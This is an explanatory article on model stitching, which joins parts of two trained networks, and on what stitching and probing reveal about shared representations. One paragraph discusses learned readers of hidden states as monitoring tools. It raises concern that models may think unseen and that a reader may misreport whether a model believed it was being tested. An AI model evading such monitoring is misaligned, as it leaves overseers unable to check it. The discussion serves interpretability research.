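# What model stitching reveals about one network reading another's representations

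## What does it mean for one network to read another's hidden states?

Model stitching is a technique for comparing trained neural networks. Researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small learned map, then measure how well the combination performs. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the technique in 2015, in a study of whether different networks learn equivalent representations. It raises the more general question of when one network can make meaningful use of another's intermediate results. The same question arises when researchers score the similarity of two networks, try to run one language model from the internal numbers of another, or train a model to describe those numbers in English.

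### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, in which the output of each is the input of the next. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that comes out belongs to one neuron, and the whole list is the network's hidden state at that layer for that input. Many papers call the hidden state an "activation".

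An observer can learn very little from a single hidden state, since it is a list of numbers without units. It becomes informative when compared with the states that other inputs produce. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) therefore work with a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A layer's representation is its mapping from inputs to hidden states, and the table is a sample of that mapping.

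Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A network is frozen when its weights stay fixed while something attached to it trains. Freezing matters because upper layers that keep learning can make up for almost any defect in the states they take in. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that retraining the upper layers can fail to distinguish the states of a trained network from those of a random one.

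The attached part is usually an affine map, which turns a state h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. An affine map can rotate, stretch, flatten or shift a cloud of states, but cannot bend it. An ordinary layer computes an affine map before its nonlinear step.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design with one further feature that matters here. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in:

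state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, to show that the stream at any depth equals the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

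### Why raw states do not transfer

Two networks can compute exactly the same function even though the hidden states of one don't work in the other. A network with two neurons is enough to show this.

In the XOR task, a network receives two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A has a first neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a second that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its last layer outputs the first neuron's output minus twice the second's. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with its last-layer weights swapped to match. Both networks solve the task on every input. The last column of the table shows what B's last layer outputs when it receives A's hidden state unchanged.

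| Input | State in A | State in B | Correct answer | B's last layer on A's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 | −3 |

The join fails on three of the four inputs because, although A's states contain everything B's do, the numbers are in the wrong positions. A permutation matrix, which is a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector, fixes this. Here its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (2, 1) into (1, 2). B's last layer then gives the correct answer for all four inputs.

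The same holds at any size. Let A's hidden state be h = σ(Wx), where σ is the nonlinear function, and let its output be ah (the fixed vectors work the same way). Reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix P, so that the first layer's weights become PW and the last layer's become aPᵀ. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, the new hidden state is Ph. The output is still aPᵀPh = ah, because PᵀP is the identity matrix. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the argument for networks of any depth in an appendix. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing in training favours one order over another.

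Training leaves more than the order of neurons open. In a ReLU network, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing the function. Transformers allow even more freedom. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports, however, that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. But that gives no reason to expect the coordinates of two separately trained models to line up.

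Permutations, rotations and rescalings are all affine maps, which is one reason to join two networks with an affine map. Separately trained networks are not usually reordered copies of each other, so experiments have to test whether such a map is enough. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, which agree on the task but compute different functions on other inputs. The patterns of similarity among hidden states are nearly uncorrelated between the two families. Reordering neurons doesn't change these patterns, so no permutation could turn one family's hidden states into the other's.

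### Five relations between a sender and a receiver

In this section, the sender is the network that supplies the hidden states, and the receiver is the network (or part of one) that takes them as input. The claim that the receiver "reads" the sender's states can mean at least five things, and arguments in this field often shift from one meaning to another.

1. *Similar geometry.* Inputs whose states lie close together in the sender also have states that lie close together in the receiver.
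2. *Predictability.* A simple map computes the receiver's states from the sender's.
3. *Decodability.* A small trained classifier can recover some fact from the sender's state.
4. *Usability.* The receiver performs well when it runs on the sender's state.
5. *Faithful report.* The receiver's output is a true account of what the sender's state contains and the sender uses.

To compare geometry, researchers run the same inputs through both networks, measure how similar each pair of states is within each network, and compare the results. In the XOR example, the states for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 2 in both A and B, and the other pairs match too. Similarity scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) are based on this kind of comparison. If the inner products match exactly, some rotation or reflection maps one set of states onto the other, so each network's states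 can be predicted from the other's. A close match guarantees less, because large features dominate the comparison and a small feature that the receiver depends on can be missing without much effect on the score.

Predictability is usually measured with linear regression, by finding the matrix that best maps one network's states to the other's and reporting the share of variation it accounts for. The result depends on the direction of the mapping, since a wide layer may determine a narrow one but not the reverse. The method also needs enough inputs, because a linear map can fit almost anything when there are more neurons than inputs. Klabunde and colleagues report a similar objection to treating all invertible linear maps as harmless.

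Testing decodability requires no second network beyond a classifier, called a probe. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where g turns the raw scores into a prediction, and learns W and b from labelled examples while the network under study stays frozen. Alain and Bengio provided an early and influential example. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses their work and warns that information can be present in a state without being linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. A successful probe can also mislead, because a flexible probe may memorise. Barez and colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the original score is little evidence about the state.

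Usability is a stricter requirement than accurate prediction, because the receiver's later layers have to work on the mapped states. A map may predict the receiver's states closely on average and still make its errors in the directions to which the receiver is most sensitive. Usability also depends on the task. A receiver that only has to tell cats from dogs can do well on states that carry no other information.

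A faithful report has to meet two conditions, and they call for different evidence. A probe bears on whether the state contains the reported fact. Whether the sender uses it is a causal matter, and the way to find out is to intervene. In amnesic probing, researchers take the direction w along which a probe finds the fact and remove it from the state:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then run the rest of the network from h′ and check whether its behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2021, found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this result as background for its own experiments. The test is more convincing when behaviour changes than when it does not because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same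 answer by another route.

Network A shows how a receiver could decode information from a state and still fail to report it faithfully. The network's state is (1, 0) for both the input (0, 1) and the input (1, 0), so no probe can tell from the state whether x₁ is 1. If we add a third neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) and give it a weight of zero in the last layer, a probe can read x₁ perfectly from the new state, but the network's output is the same with or without this neuron. A receiver that reported "the first input is 1, and the network is relying on that" would describe the contents of the state correctly but misstate how the network uses them.

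The idle neuron can also distort the geometry. Multiplying its incoming weight by 100 splits the four states into two distant groups according to x₁, but the network still computes XOR. Theiss and colleagues show that this mismatch is general in networks with one hidden layer, where two networks can have nearly uncorrelated geometries while computing exactly the same function, or highly correlated geometries while computing different ones. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest norm makes the geometry unique again. Each feature is then weighted by its contribution to the output, so an idle neuron would disappear. This result does not establish how close ordinary training brings large networks to that condition.

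These distinctions matter for learned readers, networks that researchers train to take hidden states as input and report in words what they contain. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic wants tools that inspect hidden states because people who monitor only outputs and written reasoning may miss more as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. But a learned reader's training may reward something other than a faithful report. In the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for instance, one model turns a state into text and a second rebuilds the state from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Someone who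 asks such a reader whether a model believed it was being tested needs to know whether the answer describes the model's state or is only a good guess based on the text that produced that state.

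## How does a stitching experiment work, and what did the early ones find?

Stitching is a test of usability: the receiver passes if it performs well on the sender's states.

### The procedure and the penalty

A stitching experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a layer in each network. The sender contributes everything up to its chosen layer, and the receiver contributes everything after its own. Most early experiments used two networks of the same design and cut both at the same depth.
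2. Freeze both halves.
3. Insert a stitch, usually an affine map, that takes in the sender's states and puts out vectors of the size the receiver expects.
4. Train the stitch and nothing else.
5. Run the hybrid on held-out examples and compare its errors with those of the intact receiver.

The form of the stitch depends on the networks. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a hidden state is a grid of positions with the same number of values, called channels, at each position. The usual stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, this map has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 trained numbers. An affine map on the whole state, which has 65,536 values, would need more than four billion. A 1×1 convolution also cannot move information from one part of the image to another. If the two networks'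 grids differ in size, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) first resizes the sender's grid by interpolation. The equivalent stitch for a transformer is a token-wise linear map, which applies the same map to the vector at every token position.

Let f(x) be the sender's state for an input x, r(x) the receiver's own state at the layer where the halves meet, and g the receiver's remaining layers. The intact receiver computes g(r(x)), and the stitched network computes g(s(f(x))), where s is the stitch. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the difference between their losses:

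penalty = minₛ L(g ∘ s ∘ f) − L(g ∘ r)

Here L is the loss on the task, ∘ means that one function feeds the next, and the minimum is over all stitches of the permitted kind. A penalty of zero means the receiver does as well on the sender's states as on its own, and a negative penalty means it does better. When L is an error rate, a penalty of 3 percentage points means three more mistakes per hundred images. In the XOR example, the permutation matrix is a stitch with a penalty of zero.

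Researchers can't search every possible stitch, so they train one by gradient descent and measure its loss on test data. Training may settle on a poor stitch, which makes the measured penalty too high. Some studies instead report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

### Two ways to train the stitch

In task-loss matching, the experimenter trains the stitch so that the receiver's final answers are right. With y as the correct answer and ℓ as the loss on one example, training looks for the s that minimises

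average of ℓ(g(s(f(x))), y)

In direct matching, the experimenter trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own states:

average of ‖s(f(x)) − r(x)‖²

Direct matching uses neither the labels nor the receiver's upper layers. For an affine stitch, it is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, which Balogh and Jelasity compute from 100 images. Task-loss matching is slower because every update to the stitch requires backpropagating through the frozen receiver.

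The XOR networks show how much the two objectives can differ. Network B's own state is (0, 1) when exactly one input is 1, and (1, 2) when both are. The permutation reproduces these states exactly, so it is perfect under both objectives. Another stitch, whose matrix has rows (5, 1) and (11, 0), turns A's states (1, 0) and (2, 1) into (5, 11) and (11, 22), which are far from B's. B's last layer subtracts twice the first number from the second, so it still outputs the correct answers, 1 and 0. This stitch is therefore as good as the permutation under task-loss matching, but direct matching would reject it.

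Either method can also fail on compatible networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large image models of 24 layers each: DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP 2, trained on images with text. Their stitch was a small two-layer network, and the task was to classify satellite images. With DINOv2 as the sender and the join after layer 2, task-loss matching reached only 25.1% accuracy, although linear probes on the two intact models reached 46.7% and 53.5%. Direct matching left very small errors at the join, but these could grow as they passed through the frozen layers. When Mai and colleagues first trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final hidden states and then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%. The sender's states were therefore usable, and a high penalty may only show that the stitch was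 trained badly.

### The first hybrids

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014; conference version 2015), Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether the differences between separately trained networks are real or only apparent. Their receiver was AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They used three senders of nearly the same design, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of the two.

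They trained the stitches on ImageNet by task-loss matching. An earlier experiment in the same paper supported this choice. In it, they trained maps from a network's states for an image to its states for the same image upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, maps trained to reproduce the upside-down image's states matched those states more closely, but maps trained on the task led to fewer classification errors.

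The intact AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 43% of the test images. Plugging in another network's states without any stitch raised the error above 99%, which is close to random guessing. The stitched networks had these error rates:

| Join after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
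| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

At the first layer, any of the senders worked. At the fifth, the penalty was 7 points for the sender trained on the receiver's task and 22 points for the one trained only on scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute general-purpose image features and later ones are more specific to the task.

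The journal version, *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), compared different layers and different designs. States from a late layer of VGG16, a deeper and more accurate network, lowered AlexNet's error from 42.5% to 34.9%. But when VGG16's states were passed to ResNet-50, the error stayed above 90% wherever the two were joined. ResNet-50 has residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, as in a transformer. Lenc and Vedaldi suspected that VGG16's lack of these connections was the cause, but did not test this. They also found that a network's deeper layers could replace its earlier layers much better than the reverse.

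In one control, they stitched layers of a network to themselves, where the ideal stitch copies the state. A stitch trained from random weights still lowered accuracy slightly, so a small drop in accuracy need not reflect any difference between two networks.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

Two groups independently returned to stitching in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that had the same design but started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different order. Two of the designs, the ten-layer Tiny-10 and the deeper ResNet-20, learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A third, Inception V1, learned to judge 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The researchers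 cut both networks in each pair at the same layer.

On ResNet-20, task-loss matching preserved nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst joins, after the first convolutional layer, still had 80% relative accuracy. Direct matching worked well at some layers and very poorly at others.

The results for Inception V1 look even better, with relative accuracies between 99.84% and 100.08% for task-loss matching and never below 98.7% for direct matching. But for most of the 40 attributes, one answer is much more common than the other, and a program that always gave the more common answer would score 87.6% on this scale. This baseline matters more in another of the paper's experiments, which used an ImageNet network as the sender and a CelebA network as the receiver. Relative accuracy fell from 99.77% at the shallowest join to 97.02% at the deepest, which means the deepest join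 kept only about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over the trivial program.

Csiszárik and colleagues also examined the stitches themselves. If one network were a copy of the other with its neurons reordered, a stitch made almost entirely of zeros could connect them. They pushed stitches towards this form, and direct matching broke down once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero. Task-loss matching held up better, but they concluded that the neurons of two networks typically don't correspond one to one. They also forced the states through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching again did better, which suggests that the directions in which states vary most aren't always the ones the receiver depends on.

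Bansal and colleagues ran the same kind of test on more designs. They stitched pairs of ResNet-18s at three widths, the much deeper ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which takes in pieces of an image as tokens. All the tests used CIFAR-10. Wherever they made the join, the stitched network's error was at most about 3% above the receiver's. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues call two networks "stitching-connected" if they can be joined at every layer with a low penalty, and conjecture that standard training on a given kind of data almost always produces stitching-connected networks.

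### Different training and better senders

A stronger test changes how the sender learns. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on images without labels, for example by learning to give similar states to two altered copies of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by three such methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) to a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The penalty was at most about 5%.

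They also trained CIFAR-10 senders on less informative labels. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects, and others had 10%, 50% or 100% of their labels replaced at random. The first half of each sender's layers worked as well in a normal receiver as the layers they replaced, except when all the sender's labels were random. This fits Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that early layers depend little on the task.

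The remaining experiments tested whether a better sender could improve a weaker receiver. In one, the receiver was trained on 10,000 images and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The sender trained on 25,000 images lowered the receiver's error below its original level. Training the sender for longer had the same effect. A wide network's states also improved a narrow receiver, but the reverse was not true.

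Gains of this kind need a control, because the stitch is itself trained on the task and may contribute to the improvement. Mai and colleagues insert the same stitch into each network alone and count only the improvement beyond that. They consider this control necessary for large models, which are trained on one collection of images and then tested on another, whereas earlier studies mostly used the same dataset for both. In the experiment with 25,000 images, all three senders fed the same receiver through the same kind of stitch, so the differences between their results must come largely from the senders.

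### Why the stitch must be simple

A low penalty is informative only if the stitch is too simple to replace the receiver's missing lower layers by itself. A stitch as complex as those layers could be trained to do the same computation, and the penalty would then be zero even if the stitch took the raw image as input instead of a sender network's representation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore restrict the stitch to a form that can merge with a neighbouring layer, so that the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals. They also tried larger convolutions, in which each output depends on a patch of up to 9 × 9 positions, and the error hardly changed.

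Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the stitch could produce a low penalty by itself, by joining an untrained ResNet-18 with random weights to a trained receiver. The penalty was high at later layers, as it should be if a stitch cannot make up for a bad sender, but low at early layers. They conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and note that CKA, a similarity score computed without a stitch, shows the same pattern. Whatever the reason, a low penalty at an early layer is poor evidence that two networks have *learned* anything in common. Lenc and Vedaldi's perfect scores at layer 1 come only from trained senders, so they lack this comparison.

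If the receiver's layers keep training, they can compensate for poor representations from the sender, as Bansal and colleagues found in their other check. They froze the first layers of an untrained ResNet-164, reinitialized the layers above them with random weights, and trained those upper layers on the task. Stitching leaves much less room for such compensation because only one small map is trained.

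Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show exactly how the result depends on which stitches are allowed. They measure information by how much it helps a given family of predictors, here the receiver's frozen upper layers, alone or preceded by any permitted stitch. If the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, a positive penalty equals the usable information about the correct answer that the receiver's state has and the sender's lacks. Allowing more stitches can lower this quantity but never raise it. Two networks may therefore be incompatible under rotations but compatible under affine maps, so a penalty means little unless the experimenter says which stitches were allowed.

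Their analysis also shows why one successful stitch doesn't establish similarity. A flexible enough stitch from the state just before a layer to the state just after it works perfectly, because it can compute what the layer computes. A stitch in the other direction may be impossible, because the layer may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require good stitches in both directions and score a pair of networks by the worse of the two.

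### The inference from low penalties

Bansal and colleagues set their results against two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" picture, every successful network works in its own way inside. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks all arrive at roughly the same representations. They argue for the second, and their argument comes to this:

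1. A simple stitch can realign a sender's states, but cannot do the work of the layers it replaces.
2. So if the penalty is close to zero, the sender's layers already do what the receiver's own layers did, up to a simple realignment.
3. The penalty is close to zero for networks that perform well and share a design, even if they differ in starting weights, training images or training method. Better senders even improve weaker receivers.
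4. Therefore, good networks learn similar representations.

The third premise is well supported for image classifiers of the same design. The failure to join VGG16 to ResNet-50 suggests that it doesn't extend to every pair of designs, although the training could also have caused that failure. The random-sender check supports the first premise at later layers but gives it little support at early ones.

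The second premise is harder to assess, because "what the receiver's own layers did" could mean either supplying enough for the receiver to do this particular task or mapping inputs to states in much the same way as the receiver. A low penalty shows that the sender does the first, but the conclusion requires the second. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty when they write that a stitch aligns two representations "only in the subspace that is relevant" to a low loss. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching often succeeds as the second XOR stitch does, by giving the receiver out-of-distribution states, which are vectors unlike those it processes when it runs normally.

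## Does a successful stitch show that two networks hold the same information?

Bansal and colleagues mostly joined layers at the same depth in the two networks. If the low penalties they found came from shared representations, joins between layers at very different depths should do worse, because a classifier's early states describe local features of an image and its late states mostly reflect the class. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested such joins and found that many worked well.

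### Late layers stitched into early ones

Hernandez and colleagues trained sixteen small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every residual block of the sender (a few layers bridged by one residual connection) to every block of the receiver. A sender's layer worked at receiver layers of the same or any smaller relative depth, with accuracies near 90%, although they had expected it to work well in only one place, near its own depth. Joins from an early layer to a much later one did badly. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 gave the same pattern. Controls with untrained networks mostly scored low, so the stitches were not solving the task by themselves.

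The failures are easy to understand, since joining an early layer to a late one skips the layers in between, and a simple stitch can't replace their computation. It is more surprising that stitching a late layer to an earlier one can succeed. The late state passes again through layers much like those that produced it, and those layers normally receive far more detail about the image than a late state is supposed to retain.

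Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers may keep more detail than researchers usually assume, or that the detail may not matter because the stitch only has to convey the class. They also suggest that the stitch may be "hacking" the receiver by producing unrealistic states that happen to lead to the right answers. To check, they measured how far the stitches' outputs lay from the receiver's own states. Stitches trained by task-loss matching were usually further away than stitches trained by direct matching, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, and they drew no firm conclusion. The directly matched stitches never reached high accuracy, even after thirty passes through the training data, while task-loss matching had needed four.

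### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity used this puzzle to design a sanity check for similarity measures. A measure should rank each layer as most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. They trained ten ResNet-18s, with eight residual blocks each, and ten small ViT-Ti vision transformers, with twelve blocks each, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They then stitched every block to every other and counted how often the correct block ranked first. They scored direct matching by the accuracy of the stitched network and by the error left at the join.

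| Score | One network, ResNet-18 | One network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, error at the join | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Picking at random | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Within a network, task-loss matching identified 51 of 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of 120 transformer blocks. It missed the others even though Balogh and Jelasity started training from the direct-matching solution. For a layer joined to itself, that solution is the map that leaves every state unchanged, which is already the perfect answer, but training moved away from it.

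The check is harsh, though, because a layer can fail it by a tiny margin when many layers give almost the same accuracy. Direct matching also has an advantage within a network, because a layer can reproduce its own states exactly and no other layer can do better. Between two transformers, neither method did much better than chance when scored by accuracy. The more serious problem for task-loss matching is that very distant layers can score as high as identical ones, as Hernandez and colleagues had found.

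Balogh and Jelasity suspected out-of-distribution states and built a detector for them. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier to predict an image's class from the receiver's own hidden state. Such a classifier gives each class j a raw score zⱼ, and from these scores they computed an energy:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is low when at least one class has a high score. They then trained the classifier further to keep the energy low for the receiver's states on ordinary images and raise it for the receiver's states on unrelated random images. Finally, they measured how well energy separated stitched states from the receiver's own. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stitched state has a higher energy than a randomly chosen one of the receiver's own. A value of 0.5 means that energy separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates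 them completely.

With task-loss matching, many values were close to 1, even where the stitched network's accuracy was excellent. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts, though some layers received out-of-distribution states even from themselves. With direct matching, abnormal states occurred only where accuracy was low. A ResNet rebuilt to keep its grids the same size throughout behaved in the same way, so different grid sizes were not the cause.

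This explains how a stitch can succeed without reproducing what the receiver's own layers compute, but it doesn't show that the sender lacks the receiver's information. Doubling every number in a state, for example, may make the state abnormal, but it doesn't remove any information. To show that a stitch can succeed without shared information, an experimenter needs a sender that can't have the receiver's information.

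### Colours, noise and photographs

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such senders using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version of the data, each digit has its own background colour, so either the shape or the colour gives the right label. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random background colours, which forced it to use shape, and another on plain coloured squares. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using the images that contain both cues. The stitched network reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the digit network alone.

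This could happen because a network trained on colours may still preserve information about shapes. Even in an untrained ResNet-18, a linear classifier on the early states recognises about 98% of greyscale digits. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits and trained and tested the stitch only on plain colours, with one colour standing for each digit. The new receiver was a network trained on greyscale digits, which scores 99.0% on its own task. The stitched network reached 100% at every join.

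At the earliest join in this hybrid, a plain square gives nearly the same vector at every position away from the edges. A 1×1 convolution can't create a shape from a uniform grid, so the receiver must be outputting "7" for a very odd state, one with no strokes in it.

An untrained sender also reached 100% on the plain colours at every join. Random layers are enough for a successful stitch on a task this easy, so researchers have to repeat Bansal and colleagues' untrained-sender control for each new task.

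Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with random vectors. They drew ten, one per class, and made thousands of slightly noisy copies of each. When stitched into a digit network, these clusters also matched or beat the intact receiver. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 clusters and a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also stitched an ImageNet network processing photographs from ten classes into a ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound). The stitch had to map each class of photograph to a particular species.

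| Join before | Photographs into bird-song network | Noise into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Block 2 | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| Block 3 | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| Block 4 | 46.2% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 75.6% | 100% |
| Last layer | 88.4% | 100% |
| Intact receiver on its own task | 78.0% | 76.1% |

The bird-song result is the weaker of the two. The hybrid beats the intact receiver only at the last join, where only one linear layer of the receiver remains. A linear stitch followed by a linear layer is just a linear classifier, so the 88.4% shows that an ImageNet network can separate ten kinds of ImageNet photograph, as expected. The noise result is harder to dismiss because several blocks of the receiver remain above the join.

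Smith and colleagues also question whether stitching can show that one network's representation is better than another's. On images with both cues, the colour sender improves the digit network, and the digit sender raises the colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. Judged by these gains, each representation would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raises its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so some of the gain in each case must come from training the stitch.

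### How a label can pass through without shared content

A small calculation shows why these hybrids work. Suppose the sender's states form one cluster for each of K classes, with centres c₁, …, c_K. The centres are affinely independent if the differences c₂ − c₁, …, c_K − c₁ are linearly independent. Three centres meet this condition if they don't lie on one line, and four if they don't lie in one plane. Affine independence requires at least K − 1 dimensions, which is easily met with ten classes and 64 or more neurons.

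Now choose any states t₁, …, t_K that the receiver classifies as the labels 1, …, K. Some affine map s(h) = Wh + b sends every centre to its chosen state. To find it, pick a matrix W such that

W(c_k − c₁) = t_k − t₁ for k = 2, …, K

and set b = t₁ − Wc₁. Such a W always exists, because a linear map can take linearly independent vectors anywhere. A state that lies a little way from its centre, at c_k + e, goes to t_k + We. The receiver still gives the right label as long as We is too small to cross into another class's region.

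Suppose a sender distinguishes three colours, with centres at (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for green and (0, 1) for blue. The receiver is a digit network that classifies the state (3, 1) as a 0, (5, 1) as a 1 and (3, 4) as a 2. A stitch whose matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), with b = (3, 1), sends red to 0, green to 1 and blue to 2. A slightly unusual red at (0.1, −0.1) lands at (3.2, 0.7), still close to the state for 0. The hybrid classifies every typical input correctly, although the sender has no information about digits and the stitch conveys only which of three clusters the input belongs to.

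The labels are also arbitrary. With rows (−2, −2) and (3, 0) and b = (5, 1), red becomes 1, green becomes 2 and blue becomes 0. Smith and colleagues did the equivalent with real networks by stitching a digit classifier to itself and training the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked at the later joins, but the network trained on greyscale digits lost some accuracy at the early ones. A successful stitch therefore does not prove that two states hold the same information. If it did, the network's state for a 7 would hold the same information as its state for an 8, and the network could not classify the two digits differently.

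The calculation also predicts lower accuracy for looser clusters, since We grows with e. When Smith and colleagues increased the radius of the noise around each cluster from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy in an MNIST network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the intact network's 98%. They describe the stitch and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe" that tests whether the sender's states separate the classes.

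The proof applies to an affine map on the whole state. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted, so the proof did not guarantee that the noise would work in the ImageNet network. The noise failed at the first two joins, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

How much a successful stitch shows therefore depends on how much information the task requires. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits per image, and a low penalty is evidence only about those bits. Almudévar and Ortega prove, for ideal stitches and receivers, that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed task, they also hold the same information about any coarser task derived from it. The reverse doesn't follow. Reconstructing the input is the most demanding task. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups. With the networks' states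 unchanged, pairs of layers almost always looked at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. Across more than 12,000 pairs of layers from 58 networks, they often found high stitched accuracy even where a simple map from one layer's states to the other's left large errors.

### What the objections leave standing

A defender of stitching can object that the tests with plain colours, noise and shifted labels train the stitch on a new task, whereas Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on the task the receiver had learned. It is no surprise that a trained component can relabel clusters. The colour experiment with both cues does use the receiver's original task, but information about shapes may have passed through the sender. Neither kind of test alone refutes the claim that stitching on a shared task finds shared content.

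But the class-centre calculation also applies when the two networks share a task. The last layers of a good classifier cluster its states by class, so two such networks should be easy to stitch near the top whatever cues they rely on. Stitches at early layers are also weak evidence, because even untrained senders often do well there. The middle layers are therefore the most informative. If a linear probe on the sender's middle state gets 70% and the stitched network gets 93%, the state must contain more than ready-made class clusters, and the receiver's layers must be using it. Reporting the probe's accuracy beside the stitched accuracy would make low penalties much easier to interpret.

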